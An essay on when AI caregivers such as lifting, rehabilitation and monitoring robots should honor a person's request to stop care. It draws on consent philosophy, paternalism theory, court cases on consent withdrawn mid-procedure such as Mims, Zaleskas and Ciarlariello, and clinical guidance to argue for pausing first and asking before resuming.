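# When an AI caregiver should honor a stop request that conflicts with the person's welfare

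## The question and the machines it concerns

An AI caregiver is a robot or software system that gives personal care, or that prompts a person, monitors them or alerts others about their care. A stop request is any word, gesture or movement that person uses to ask for the care to stop. Most stop requests raise no difficulty because granting them does no harm, but sometimes stopping may harm the person who asks. For example, a woman says "stop" when a robot has carried her halfway from her bed to her wheelchair. A man says "stop" while a rehabilitation robot is stretching his stiff elbow, which may stay stiff if the stretching ends early. A person with dementia who has lain in soiled sheets since the morning says "stop" to the machine washing them and pushes its arm away.

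Nurses and doctors also hear "stop" in these situations, and most of the thinking about how to respond comes from medicine, law and moral philosophy. A nurse relies on judgment in the moment, but a machine's designers have to decide much of its response in advance, for people they will never meet.

### Consent as a continuing permission

Consent makes it permissible to touch someone in a way that would otherwise wrong them, but only until they withdraw it. The British Medical Association's *Consent toolkit* (2019) describes consent as "a continuing process, rather than a one-off decision". Under NHS Scotland's *Refusal and withdrawal of consent*, a patient may withdraw consent at any time, even after signing the form. Doctors who follow *Decision making and consent*, from their UK regulator, the General Medical Council, review the patient's decision immediately before giving care, and at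 intervals if the care continues. A stop request withdraws consent when it cancels permission for the act under way.

The moral rule behind this guidance is strict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, it is impermissible to intervene substantially in the body or private sphere of an adult with capacity (roughly, the ability to make the decision in question) without her consent, at least where no third party is in severe danger. This applies even if the intervention would help her, or if she repeatedly agreed to it before changing her mind.

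The reason a person's latest word should win is less obvious than it looks. In *Fickle Consent*, Dougherty imagines Alfred, who has long wanted an earring, books a friend to pierce his ear and loses his nerve on the day. The friend may not pierce the ear, even knowing that Alfred will regret backing out. Promises are different, since Alfred could not cancel a promise to help a friend move house by announcing that he took it back. Respect for autonomy does not by itself explain the difference, because Alfred would be governing his own life whichever of his two decisions the friend followed. Dougherty argues that people's interests are best served by a general rule that present dissent overrides past consent, even if the rule sometimes serves them badly. Two limits on the rule are important for care. Other considerations, including welfare, can outweigh the dissent, and the dissent must be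 "well-formed", meaning that the person is in a suitable state of mind when voicing it.

According to the BMA, doctors must accept a competent patient's refusal of treatment even if the patient will die as a result. But patients cannot demand whatever treatment they like, and someone on an organ waiting list has no claim to the next kidney merely because they want it. The same asymmetry applies to caregivers. A robot that never begins the lift leaves the woman in bed, which may be a failure of care, but one that carries on after she refuses is handling her body against her will. Sun (2025), in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, concludes that the bar for giving consent should be high and the bar for revoking it low, because acting on someone's body without consent is a serious wrong and holding back after they consent is not a comparable one.

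The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consent compares a doctor who examines a man's testicles for cancer without asking with one who studies a mole on his cheek from across the desk. Both doctors are looking for cancer and neither blocks any plan of the patient's, but only the first does something gravely wrong, because the wrong lies in the touching. By that measure, washing someone who protests is worse than most other care given over protest, however much good the wash does.

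The presumption in favour of stopping weakens once the act is under way. Before the lift, the machine can do nothing and leave the woman where she was. Halfway across, it must handle her whether it holds her there, lowers her or finishes the transfer, and letting go would be worse than any of these. She has withdrawn permission for the transfer, but it would be unreasonable to take her as refusing to be set down safely. How much further handling this excuses depends on the feasibility of stopping, meaning whether the act can end at this point without harm to life or health.

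### What "stop" may express

"Stop" can mean at least three things. A man who says it while having his stiff elbow stretched may have decided to refuse any more of the treatment. He may be crying out in distress at the top of the stretch, without having formed a view about whether the session should go on. Or he may want half a minute to get his breath, after which he expects the next repetition.

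The right response depends on whether the person has decided to stop, is in distress, or wants a pause. A decision ends the session, and a new one needs new consent. If the person is in distress, someone should find out what hurts, change it, and then ask whether to continue. If they want a pause, the machine should wait. In all three cases, the machine should first take the force off the elbow. A machine that can halt harmlessly can therefore do so before anyone knows what the person meant, but the meaning must be understood before it starts again. The meaning matters immediately only when halting is itself dangerous, and then a mistake in either direction is serious. The machine could use force on someone who has refused because it mistook their decision for a cry of distress, or it could mistake a cry for a decision and abandon someone in the middle of something they wanted.

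Philosophers disagree about what it takes to withdraw consent. If consent is a state of mind, a yelp from someone who has not changed their mind withdraws nothing. If consent is something people communicate, words and body language can withdraw it regardless of what the person is thinking. Sun assumes the communicative view for the sake of argument and treats a patient's spoken resistance as a withdrawal on its face. That seems the safer default for a machine, which has little to go on besides the person's words and movements.

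### Soft and hard paternalism

If the request is a decision, the machine can halt safely, and halting will leave the person worse off, then continuing would be paternalism. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002) gives three conditions for paternalism: an act interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, that person does not consent to it, and the only reason for the act is a belief that it will do them good.

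The classic discussion is John Stuart Mill's bridge example in *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge, and there is no time to warn him. Mill says a bystander may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because "he does not desire to fall into the river". If the harm is only a risk, Mill allows only a warning, since nobody else can judge whether the risk is worth running. He makes an exception for a child, for someone delirious, and for anyone in a "state of excitement or absorption" that prevents reflection.

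Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, built a theory on that exception. He accepted soft paternalism, which overrides a choice only because it is not sufficiently informed, voluntary or competent. He rejected hard paternalism, which overrides an informed, voluntary and competent choice for the person's own good. Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that coercion, factual mistakes, bad reasoning, haste, or an emotional state unsuited to clear thought make a choice less voluntary. A choice is protected only if it is "voluntary enough", and the standard rises with the size and irreversibility of the harm at stake. Feinberg was writing about criminal law, so applying his theory to a caregiver stretches it, though Arneson reads Feinberg's idea of personal sovereignty as binding private individuals as well.

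Soft and hard paternalists would treat the woman in the robot's arms differently. If she cries "stop" because she wrongly believes the robot is dropping her, a soft paternalist may keep her where she is for as long as it takes to tell her that she is secure. On Dworkin's account, the interference is justified only to establish whether she knows what she is choosing, and once she does, her choice stands. A robot with a loudspeaker can tell her this in a few seconds, so Mill's condition that there be no time to warn will seldom hold. If she replies that she knows she is secure and that another day in bed may give her a pressure sore, but wants to go back to bed anyway, only a hard paternalist will carry her on to the chair.

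The case of the man and his elbow depends on whether pain can make a refusal less than voluntary. Dougherty thinks it can. If a patient agreed to surgery without anaesthetic and then begs the surgeon to stop, Dougherty holds that the patient is too disturbed for the plea to count, and that the surgeon may plausibly go on. Sun calls going on a violation, because pain and fear are legitimate reasons to withdraw consent and people underestimate them when calm. Sun compares this to sex. If someone agreed beforehand but is then too frightened to continue, going on wrongs them more gravely the more frightened they are.

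Sun's position is stronger, at least for care. If pain disqualified refusals, any painful treatment could continue over the patient's objection. The surgical case is probably persuasive because the open wound makes stopping less feasible, not because the patient is in pain. The man's elbow has no open wound. If he understands that the joint may stiffen and has simply had enough, soft paternalism does not justify another repetition.

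Soft paternalism supports washing a person with advanced dementia who may not grasp what is happening or why, but it doesn't settle the question if they protest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consent points out that a "No" to an intervention in the body often counts even when the person could not have given a valid "Yes". Sun explains this by separating autonomy, which favours what people want when calm, from bodily integrity, which concerns how a person experiences their body at this moment. In Sun's example, a woman tells her family to commit her to hospital if she ever becomes suicidal, even against her will, and later pleads with them not to. They are right to commit her, but they also feel something like guilt, which Sun takes as evidence of a real moral infraction. If Sun is right, a person's lack of capacity can make it right to continue a wash, but their protest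 still matters, and making the wash slower, shorter or an hour later is worth considerable inconvenience.

Arneson thinks Feinberg's absolute ban on hard paternalism fails because some interferences are much slighter than others. A seat-belt law and a theocracy that dictates every serious choice are both paternalistic, and he calls an absolute ban "fanaticism" when the interference is slight and the good at stake is enormous. His argument against absolute bans is hard to reject, but it gives a designer limited help. It justifies interference only by someone who can tell a slight imposition from a heavy one, and a small benefit from a large one, for a particular person on a particular day.

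### What AI caregivers do in late 2026

The machines in ordinary use mostly talk. Many older people have nothing closer to a care robot than a robot vacuum cleaner or a speaker with a voice assistant such as Alexa, according to ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026); some companies sell tabletop companions such as ElliQ. Hospitals and care homes in France are testing conversational robots and an AI voice with people who have Alzheimer's disease, according to Euronews' *How AI and robots provide companionship for people with Alzheimer's* (2026).

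Some care robots are being piloted, a stage between laboratory research and commercial sale. In Durham, New Hampshire, a wheeled robot called Stretch 4 is in the home of Brenda and Brian Marquis as part of a University of New Hampshire project. Several times a day it prompts Brian, who has a brain injury and dementia, to eat lunch, drink water or exercise along with a video on its screen. The spoken prompt for exercise ends "Please answer yes or no", which lets Brian accept or refuse but gives him no obvious way to add a reason such as "my knee hurts today".

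Care robots that touch people are rarer. Tapomayukh Bhattacharjee of Cornell University has placed a feeding robot in a home for a month, according to The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026). The news portal 凤凰网 reported in *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅，2030年还能换尿布，赛博养老有着落了？* (2026) that a Shenzhen company has released humanoid robots meant to help with toileting, bathing, feeding and transfers, and that Chinese nursing homes and community centres are trying out similar products. The portal said these products spare care workers repeated lifting and lower the risk of pressure sores and falls, but gave no figures.

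Lifting a person without human help is still at the prototype stage. Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026), in *Into My Arms*, report what they believe is the first transfer of a medical mannequin from bed to wheelchair by a humanoid robot without human intervention. Japanese robots lifted real people between 2006 and 2015, but a caregiver did part of the work, such as raising the legs. The humanoid robot, AIREC, moved a 15 kg mannequin by replaying movements learned in simulation, and the same replay sometimes failed. Its shoulder motors deliver 220 newton-metres of torque, but holding a 50 kg person would take about 375. The team also points out that a typical neural-network controller comes with no guarantee that a small change in circumstances won't lead to an unsafe action.

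The controller in that work receives data on the robot's own joints, forces and balance and on the positions of the person's body, but not speech, so it cannot respond to a spoken request to stop. When Miller and colleagues pushed the simulated person about at random during training, to imitate spasms and tremors, the controller learned to hold the body more tightly. That is the right response to a spasm, but it is close to the opposite of what a woman is asking for when she tries to push herself free.

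Even so, there is demand for machines that touch people. In surveys reported by The Korea Daily, 115 nursing-home workers ranked moving and transferring people first among the jobs they wanted machines to take on. But of 104 people over 65 living in the community, 31.7% worried about robots touching their bodies.

### When the machine only talks or watches

Software is easy to stop because it isn't physically holding anyone up. The harm comes later, such as a missed tablet or a fall that nobody hears about. Such systems might seem to avoid the problem because they leave people free to choose. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein counts reminders and warnings as nudges, which are influences that leave every option open, and someone reminded by a robot to drink is still free not to.

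That holds for the first reminder. Once he has said "stop reminding me", the next one lacks his consent and is justified only by his own good, so it meets two of Dworkin's three conditions for paternalism. Whether it also interferes with his autonomy is debatable, but a voice in his own living room that he cannot switch off surely does. Watching him is a clearer case, because the consent requirement covers the private sphere as well as the body. Sun's argument is limited to bodily consent, but Dougherty's extends further, and one of the examples in *Fickle Consent* is a neighbour who withdraws permission to cross her lawn.

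The size of the intrusion also matters. Arneson's objection to absolute rules is most persuasive when the intrusion is a single extra reminder about insulin, and much less so when it is a camera in the bathroom. The older Koreans most often wanted such machines to do safety checks during toileting and bathing (32.7%), but a person can want these checks in general and still want them turned off on a particular night.

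Alerts involve someone besides the person being monitored. A daughter who believes a monitor is running may have stopped phoning her mother in the evening. If her mother tells the monitor to stop and it does so without telling the daughter, the daughter will take the lack of alerts to mean that her mother is fine. If it sends the daughter a message that monitoring has ended, it reveals something her mother may have wanted to keep private.

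## How courts decide whether consent was withdrawn mid-procedure

Patients sometimes sue doctors or technicians who carried on after the patient told them to stop. In the United States they usually sue for medical battery, the civil wrong of touching a patient in the course of care without consent. Unlike in a malpractice case, the patient doesn't have to show that the care fell below professional standards, so careful treatment that helps her is still battery if she refused it. If she agreed to the treatment at the outset, the dispute is about whether she withdrew her consent and whether the clinician could still have stopped.

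### The two-part test

Many American courts use a test from the Georgia Court of Appeals' *Mims v. Boland* (1964). Mims, the patient, had a colostomy, a surgical opening through which the bowel empties. She had arranged an examination with barium, a liquid that shows up on X-rays, and expected to drink it, as she had before, but the staff gave it as an enema. She testified that she asked to insert the tube herself, because she knew how to do it without pain, and tried to take it from Woolley, one of the defendants, who refused. As the barium went in, she told him it was all she could take. She begged him and a doctor not to give her any more, and shook so badly that they had to hold her on the table.

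The judges found no earlier ruling, in any jurisdiction, on whether a patient can withdraw consent once treatment is under way. They ruled that she can, but set two conditions for holding the clinician liable. First, her words or acts must be "subject to no other inference", come from "a clear and rational mind", and leave reasonable people in no doubt that she has withdrawn consent. Second, stopping at that point must be medically feasible without harm to her health or life.

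The patient has to prove both conditions, and can prove feasibility only with medical evidence. The judges put this burden on her because a doctor who stops a treatment may cause the patient's death and then face a malpractice suit, a criminal charge or the contempt of colleagues, while a doctor who continues may face a suit for battery. The judges feared that with a lower standard, patients could harass doctors with lawsuits whenever a treatment was less than a complete success.

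Mims failed on both conditions. No doctor testified that the staff could safely have stopped the enema at any stage, and the judges classed her protests as complaints of pain and disagreement about method. That reading is hard to reconcile with her testimony, because begging for no more barium is asking for the enema to end. The rule that complaints of pain do not withdraw consent therefore comes from a case in which the patient did more than complain. Later opinions obscure this. In the Kentucky Supreme Court's *Coulter v. Thomas* (2000), the majority wrote that Mims merely wanted to insert the tube herself and complained of discomfort. In *Jo Ann Pallacovitch v. Waterbury Hospital* (2012), a Connecticut Superior Court judge wrote that Mims never asked the defendant to discontinue the procedure.

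### What a patient has to say

A patient can withdraw consent without using the word "stop". In *Pugsley v. Privette* (1980), a Supreme Court of Virginia case, Phyllis Privette had signed a consent form for exploratory abdominal surgery but wanted Dr Hall, the hospital's chief of surgery, to be present. On the operating table, she learned that he was busy elsewhere. She said she did not want to be put to sleep until he came, and at that moment felt the anaesthetic enter her vein. Her surgeon testified that he thought she only wanted to say "hi" to Hall. The operation damaged the tube draining what turned out to be her only working kidney, and she spent several weeks in a coma. The jury found no negligence but awarded her $75,000 for battery.

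The Virginia judges upheld the award. They held that a patient can withdraw consent if she does so in time and unequivocally, and that it made no difference whether Hall's presence would have helped. Privette had set a condition rather than refusing outright, and the surgeon could either meet it or cancel the operation. The judges suggested that the nurse anaesthetist who put her to sleep may have escaped liability because she had heard about Hall only minutes earlier and may not have understood what Privette was telling her. An AI caregiver could easily be in the nurse's position if the person instructing it knows about a condition that it doesn't.

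The Kentucky case is the closest to one about a machine. Shirley Coulter was awake while a surgeon removed a lump from her eyelid, and an automatic blood pressure cuff on her arm inflated at set intervals. By her account, the first inflation hurt so much that she said, "Take it off. I can't stand it." It inflated twice more before anyone removed it. The surgeon and the nurse remembered her saying only that the cuff was tight, and said that patients often complain about cuffs. The nurse acknowledged that she might have triggered an extra inflation herself, as nurses do when a reading looks unreliable.

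The trial judge let the jury consider only negligence, and Coulter lost. The Kentucky Supreme Court sent the battery claim back for trial because a jury that believed her could treat "take it off" as withdrawal. Two of the seven justices dissented, finding that neither version of her words amounted to withdrawal. Coulter objected only to the cuff, and the eyelid surgery went on without it, so a patient can apparently withdraw consent to one part of her care and leave the rest in place. The cuff kept inflating on schedule regardless of what she said, so only the people in the room could act on her words, and they had heard many patients complain before.

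Pain alone has not been enough to show that a patient withdrew consent. In *Yoder v. Cotton* (2008), Randy Yoder was claiming compensation for an injury at work and had to see a neurologist chosen by his employer. He warned the doctor that he had had shoulder surgery less than a month before, and later claimed that the doctor had permanently injured the shoulder by moving it. Yoder had mentioned some pain but never asked the doctor to stop, and his own tape of the visit, much of it unintelligible, contained no such request. The Supreme Court of Nebraska held that he had consented by attending and cooperating, and had not withdrawn that consent.

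They also shortened the Georgia test. Under the shorter version, the patient must use language that unequivocally revokes consent and is open to no other reasonable interpretation, and stopping must be medically feasible. This version omits the phrase "clear and rational mind", and a far-fetched reading of the patient's words can no longer defeat her claim. The Supreme Court of Guam adopted this wording in *Levin v. United States* (2016). Steven Levin says he withdrew his consent to cataract surgery at least twice, first when he saw the surgical equipment and later under anaesthetic. The court was answering a question of law from a federal court, so it did not decide whether he had withdrawn consent.

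A patient in Nebraska can consent by walking into a doctor's office, but can withdraw that consent only in unmistakable words. Sun argued for the reverse, with a high bar for giving consent and a low one for revoking it. The courts' concern is fairness to doctors. The Connecticut Superior Court quotes a Tennessee decision, *Hartman v. LeCorps* (1989), on the "impossible position" of a doctor whose patient silently changes his mind, and who risks a lawsuit either by treating him or by not treating him. This is a good reason to disregard a change of mind that nobody could detect, but a much weaker one when the patient is crying out.

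### The X-rays of Donna Zaleskas

On 4 August 2011 Donna Zaleskas, who was dying of cancer in a Boston hospital, had severe pain in her left leg and knee, and her doctor ordered six X-ray images. James Connors, the lead technologist, told her mother, Margaret, and her sister, Kara, that he would stop if Donna was in too much pain. He would not let Kara stay in the room, so she and Margaret waited just outside. Afterwards he told them that he had ended the examination after five images, but according to the court record the technologists took all six.

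As soon as she got home, Kara wrote that her sister Donna had pleaded "please, please, please" and had gone on wailing and begging them to stop, and that the X-rays ended ten minutes later. According to a hospital report written after the family complained, Kara and Margaret heard Donna beg "please stop" over a 20-minute period. According to Kara's notes of a later phone call, hospital staff acknowledged Donna's request and accepted that the examination could have ended sooner. But when lawyers questioned the two women more than five years later, Kara was not sure that Donna had ever said "stop", and Margaret could not recall. Connors denied that Donna had asked, but testified that it is never reasonable to continue an X-ray once a patient has indicated that she wants it to stop.

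The images showed a new fracture in Donna's thigh bone, which the hospital treated with a brace. She died six days after the examination. Her family sued, and the trial judge ruled for the hospital without a trial, largely because the family had no expert witness.

In *Zaleskas v. Brigham and Women's Hospital* (2020), the Massachusetts Appeals Court reversed that ruling on battery. It held that a patient can sue if she unambiguously withdraws consent after treatment has begun, stopping is medically feasible, and the clinician continues. Complaints of pain and discomfort are not enough to withdraw consent, but a reasonable jury could find that "stop", or words to that effect, was enough in these circumstances.

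The family did not need an expert to testify that stopping was feasible. The judges reasoned that ordinary people understand what it is to have someone touch and position their body for an X-ray, and that nothing about such an examination suggests stopping would be dangerous. The technologists had also undermined any suggestion of danger by saying that they stopped after five images. The judges accepted that other procedures may require expert evidence.

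The judges sent the battery claim back for trial because a jury had to decide whether Donna said "stop", whether the technologists ended the examination early, and whether they could have ended it sooner. The judges did not find that anyone had committed battery. The number of images was also disputed, and the judges thought that if the technologists took six but told the family five, a jury could infer that they might have been hiding Donna's request to stop. The judges also revived the mother's and sister's claims for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The negligence claims failed for lack of an expert.

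The judges distinguished between two phrases Donna may have said. "Please, please, please" might count only as a complaint, while "please stop" could withdraw consent. But Connors had told the family that he would stop if she was in too much pain, and by that standard her wailing alone was enough reason to stop.

### Stopping and starting again

*Le consentement aux actes médicaux et le droit à l'autodétermination* (Bélanger-Hardy, 1993) recounts *Ciarlariello v. Schacter*, which the Supreme Court of Canada decided that year. Doctors in Toronto stopped a test when the patient told them to, and the case depended on how they restarted it. Mrs Ciarlariello, who spoke mainly Italian, had bleeding around the brain, and doctors were looking for the burst artery by injecting dye through a catheter in her groin. During the second such test, in December 1980, she began to moan and scream, breathed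 too fast and drew up her legs. The radiologist secured the catheter so that it would not break inside her. When she got her breath back, she cried out that it was enough and told them to stop.

They partly withdrew the catheter, calmed her, and tested her right hand, which had gone numb. After about ten minutes, most of the feeling and movement had returned. A second doctor, Keller, explained that they had one artery left to examine, which would take five minutes, and Mrs Ciarlariello said they could continue. The last injection set off an extremely rare reaction that left her almost completely paralysed.

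Ontario's Court of Appeal treated the decision to continue the procedure as a medical one, in which "legal precision must give way to medical judgment". The Supreme Court of Canada gave priority to the patient's right to decide, and held that this includes the right to stop a procedure already under way. The doctors still won, because the patient had withdrawn her consent and then given it again.

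Bélanger-Hardy is uneasy about that second consent. Mrs Ciarlariello gave it ten minutes after a terrifying episode, lying on an examination table with a catheter still in her groin and medical staff around her. Keller's remarks were true and relevant, but she proposed going on instead of offering a choice between continuing and ending the test. Bélanger-Hardy regards this as a mild form of manipulation, not serious enough to make the doctors liable. She would have preferred that the doctors leave the room for a few minutes while a social worker or the patient's daughter helped Mrs Ciarlariello understand what she was choosing.

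The same concern applies to a rehabilitation robot that pauses at a man's request and then tells him there are only two repetitions left. The information may help him, but it would be fairer to add, "Would you like to do them, or finish here?" If the robot first takes the force off his elbow, he also doesn't have to decide in the position he was trying to get out of.

### When it is too late to stop

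Jo Ann Pallacovitch went to a Connecticut hospital for a routine blood test. The technician drew the first vial without trouble, but when he went to draw a second, she felt intense pain and asked him to stop. He finished taking the blood. The Connecticut Superior Court accepted that a patient can sue in such a case, but threw out her battery claim because her complaint did not state that stopping was feasible. The judge acknowledged that proving feasibility may sometimes not require an expert. Taking a needle out of an arm seems a clear example, so the result seems harsh.

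Levin argued that feasibility is a defence, so this burden should shift to the clinician, who would have to prove that stopping was unsafe. The Supreme Court of Guam disagreed, repeating the Georgia court's fear of harassment. Levin's argument has considerable merit, because the clinician usually knows far more than the patient about whether the procedure could have been stopped.

Courts also differ on how much harm stopping must threaten before it is too late to withdraw consent. Georgia's test refers to any detriment to the patient's health or life. Canada's exception is narrower and applies when medical evidence shows that stopping would endanger the patient's life or cause immediate and serious problems for the patient's health. In Wisconsin, *Schreiber v. Physicians Insurance Co.* (1999) concerned a woman who withdrew her consent during labour. According to the Supreme Court of Guam,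 the Wisconsin judges accepted that almost every procedure reaches a point of no return, which varies by procedure. Until then, the patient can withdraw consent as long as other viable treatments exist. The woman's withdrawal was effective because she had stated it clearly and still had alternatives.

Read literally, the Georgia version gives patients less control during a procedure than before it. Under *Shine v. Vega* (1999), for instance, Massachusetts clinicians must respect a capable patient's refusal of even life-saving treatment in an emergency. If any detriment to health makes it too late to stop, a patient who could have refused the whole treatment beforehand could not end it halfway if finishing would do her some good.

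Bélanger-Hardy avoids this result by reading the Canadian exception to cover situations in which leaving would abandon the patient, such as when there is an open wound to close or a catheter to remove. On her reading, the exception does not entitle the doctor to complete the treatment against the patient's will. The Massachusetts Appeals Court made a similar allowance in a footnote, saying that if Donna Zaleskas's family won, their damages could not include the pain of returning her to her bed, since someone had to do that regardless of what she had said.

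The distinction applies well to care. A robot carrying a woman still has to set her down, but if the bed is just as near, her objection counts against continuing to the wheelchair. In Georgia, a stiffer elbow next month would count as a detriment to health for the man using the rehabilitation robot, but it doesn't make stopping now unsafe.

### Patients under sedation

In an English case from 2015, a patient's negligence claim failed because she had been sedated and her life was in danger. *Connolly v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust*, a summary by the barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, describes how the 52-year-old woman went in for an angiogram, an examination of the arteries of the heart. Doctors tried to reach the arteries through her arm and, when that failed, through her groin. They found a life-threatening blockage and switched from examining her to treating her. She sued, saying she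 had withdrawn her consent before they went in through the groin.

The judge was not satisfied that the patient had withdrawn consent, and found that painkillers and sedation had left her without the capacity to do so. The judge also found that it was reasonable to continue once the emergency arose, because stopping would have killed her. Given this danger, the result did not depend on her state of mind.

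The South Carolina Supreme Court's *Linog v. Yampolsky* (2008) involved no such danger. Nitus Linog was so afraid of dentists that she chose intravenous sedation for gum surgery. The sedation only partly worked. According to the judges, she turned her head and mumbled throughout, and the dentist gave up after three and a half hours with a quarter of the work done.

*Final Brief of Appellant*, by Linog's lawyers Fudenberg and Waggoner, gives a more disturbing account. They wrote it to persuade, but they cited the clinicians' own evidence. Linog had said "Stop", "Go away" and "Let me out of here", mixed with gibberish. Her arms were in restraints. When she began talking, the anaesthetist deepened the sedation.

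The judges in South Carolina abolished the separate claim of medical battery. A patient there who says she withdrew consent must sue for malpractice. She must also bring an expert to testify that the clinician departed from professional standards, unless the matter is one of common knowledge. The plaintiff, Linog, had no expert, so she lost. In a footnote, the judges expressed "serious doubts" that a heavily sedated patient could ever revoke consent.

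That doubt is reasonable for mumbling, but if sedation invalidates a protest, a clinician can override one by giving more of the drug. Fudenberg and Waggoner quote a defence expert who disagreed, saying that a medicated patient cannot give consent but can still withdraw it. Linog's surgery was elective, and the dentist did eventually stop, so taking her words seriously an hour or two earlier would apparently have done her little harm.

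### From damages to design

These rules determine when a clinician has to pay damages, and they probably set too high a bar for a carer deciding whether to pause. A court that wrongly finds battery takes money and reputation from someone who may have acted in good faith, so it has reason to insist on unambiguous words, whereas a carer who pauses needlessly usually loses a minute. The clinicians in these cases recognised a lower bar themselves. Connors said that one should always stop when a patient indicates a wish to stop, and the other technologists testified that they normally stopped on request. Bélanger-Hardy advises doctors to stop if there is the slightest doubt about whether a patient is trying to withdraw consent.

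The worry about harassing doctors also has less force when a machine is doing the work. A robot will not become more hesitant because a previous patient sued. Its manufacturer and the care home that runs it can be sued, but they can work out in advance when a lift or a wash can safely end, which a surgeon often cannot do for an operation. It seems fair to expect them to do so, and to have the machine treat stopping as feasible unless they have established that it is not. Designers ought therefore to accept Levin's argument about the burden of proof.

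It is less clear how battery law would apply to a robot. The Kentucky Supreme Court calls battery an intentional tort, a wrong committed deliberately, and the Supreme Court of Virginia stressed that Privette's surgeon operated knowing she had withdrawn consent. If a woman alone at home says "stop" to a robot, no person has heard her and decided to continue. A manufacturer might even be safer from a battery claim if its robot has no microphone, like the lifting controller that Miller and colleagues built, although a court could well consider that omission negligent. Software that only reminds or monitors falls outside the tort because it touches nobody.

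A lower threshold for stopping has drawbacks, some of which appear in the cases. Staff told the Kentucky court that complaints about blood pressure cuffs are very common, so a cuff that deflated at every complaint would often leave a surgeon without readings. Donna Zaleskas's X-rays showed a fracture that might have gone undetected if the examination had stopped at her first cry. Interruptions can also cause injury. If the radiologist in Toronto had let go the moment his patient screamed, the catheter might have broken inside her. A person with painful joints may prefer one quick transfer to a slow one with five pauses. Care staff who tire of false alarms may also turn off the stop feature.

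Most of this is an argument against abandoning care at the first sound of distress, but a much weaker argument against pausing. The Toronto doctors secured the catheter, stopped, found out what was wrong and asked before going on, even though the patient's first protest was only a scream. Their example suggests counting more kinds of protest as requests to stop, while still requiring that stopping be safe. This would still cause some needless pauses. Court cases don't show how many, because people seldom sue over a pause. They seldom sue even over an ignored refusal if all goes well. The Supreme Court of Virginia observed that Privette, for example, would most likely not have gone to court if her recovery had been uneventful.

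## Telling a refusal from a cry of pain

When a patient objects during treatment, the practitioner usually has to respond before knowing whether the objection is a refusal. The Department of Health's *Reference guide to consent for examination or treatment* (2009) sets out what health staff in England should do in that situation. It applies to personal care, such as help with dressing, as well as to surgery, so it fits most care-robot tasks that involve touching the person.

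### Stop, ask, explain

The practitioner first stops, "if at all possible". She then finds out what is troubling the person and explains what may happen if they leave the procedure unfinished. She needs the person's consent before continuing. The main exception is when stopping "would genuinely put the life of the person at risk", and even then she may continue only until the risk has passed.

For the man with the stiff elbow, the robot would take the force off the joint, ask what is wrong, tell him that the elbow may stiffen if he ends early, and ask whether he wants to go on. If he says no, the robot ends the session. The exception does not apply here, because a stiff elbow is not life-threatening.

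The robot should stop before it asks why, because someone who has to explain himself while it is still pulling on his arm may say whatever ends the pulling. The robot's own explanation of what could happen if care stops can also become pressure. Medical Protection's *Withdrawing consent* advises doctors in Ireland to describe the consequences "without implying coercion" and to assure patients that stopping will not compromise their care. A woman who depends on one robot for every wash and every meal needs that assurance more than most patients do.

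The Department of Health also warns that what sounds like an objection is sometimes "a cry of pain rather than withdrawal of consent". Even then, its advice is to stop first, and it adds only that reassurance may allow the practitioner to continue with the person's consent. The distinction therefore matters after the pause, whereas in a lawsuit such as the Zaleskas family's it can decide whether a battery occurred.

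Pain, panic and shock can also reduce a person's capacity, so the practitioner should try to establish whether the person can withdraw consent at that moment. If they can't, continuing in their best interests is sometimes justified, but the department says this "should not be used as an excuse to ignore distress". Medical Protection is stricter and tells doctors to stop as soon as it is safe if a patient who lacks capacity indicates that they want a procedure to stop because of pain or discomfort. Stopping seems the better first response for a machine, but it doesn't settle what to do when washing a person hurts them every time.

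### What endoscopists do

This routine is harder to apply during a colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel. The procedure can hurt, the patient is often sedated, and an unfinished examination may miss a cancer. Ward and colleagues (1999), in *Issues of consent in colonoscopy*, sent questionnaires to 100 members of the British Society of Gastroenterology and to 100 patients who had had the procedure under sedation. Of the 59 eligible consultants who replied, one would stop at a single request, 51 would stop if the patient asked repeatedly, and seven would finish the procedure, although one of those seven believed that a sedated patient can make a rational decision.

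Of the 51 patients who returned usable answers, 25 thought the doctor should stop immediately and 26 thought the doctor should continue. The survey is small and 27 years old, and it asked about a hypothetical request, so it is poor evidence of what doctors do now. The patients' answers are harder to dismiss because they had all been through the procedure. About half would apparently have wanted the doctor to carry on, but a doctor who hears "stop" from an unfamiliar patient cannot tell whether that patient is one of them.

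British guidance has since taken the same position as the 25. *Guideline for obtaining valid consent for gastrointestinal endoscopy procedures* (Everett, Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) requires the endoscopist to stop immediately if a patient who appears to have capacity, "whether sedated or not", clearly indicates that the procedure should end, unless stopping risks serious harm. If capacity is uncertain, the endoscopist should presume that the patient probably has it and stop as soon as it is safe. Patients with a tube down their throat cannot speak, so staff should agree hand or arm signals with them. *Individualised consent for endoscopy* (Burr, Penman and colleagues, 2023) updated this guideline without replacing it.

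This differs sharply from the South Carolina judges' "serious doubts" about whether a heavily sedated patient can revoke consent. Everett and colleagues are much less willing to accept new consent than a withdrawal. If the endoscopist finds something that calls for treatment the patient never agreed to, they think a discussion during the procedure is unlikely to produce valid consent, and they advise waiting unless the danger is immediate. Written guidance for ordinary hospital practice thus already includes Sun's asymmetry between giving and revoking consent.

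A patient who stops a procedure he had consented to may still agree to resume it. In Medical Protection's example, Mr D finds his colonoscopy extremely uncomfortable and insists that it stop, just as the surgeon notices a suspicious growth. The surgeon stops and explains, and Mr D agrees to more sedation so that the surgeon can finish and take a sample. He probably chose well, but he decided minutes after severe discomfort and in response to alarming news, a situation close to the one that troubled Bélanger-Hardy in the Toronto case.

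Pain can be a reason to stop even when it isn't a refusal. Everett and colleagues advise endoscopists to consider ending the procedure if pain persists, "regardless of the patient's consent", because continuing may be unsafe. A robot that correctly decides that the man's yelp was not a refusal still has to find out whether it is injuring his elbow.

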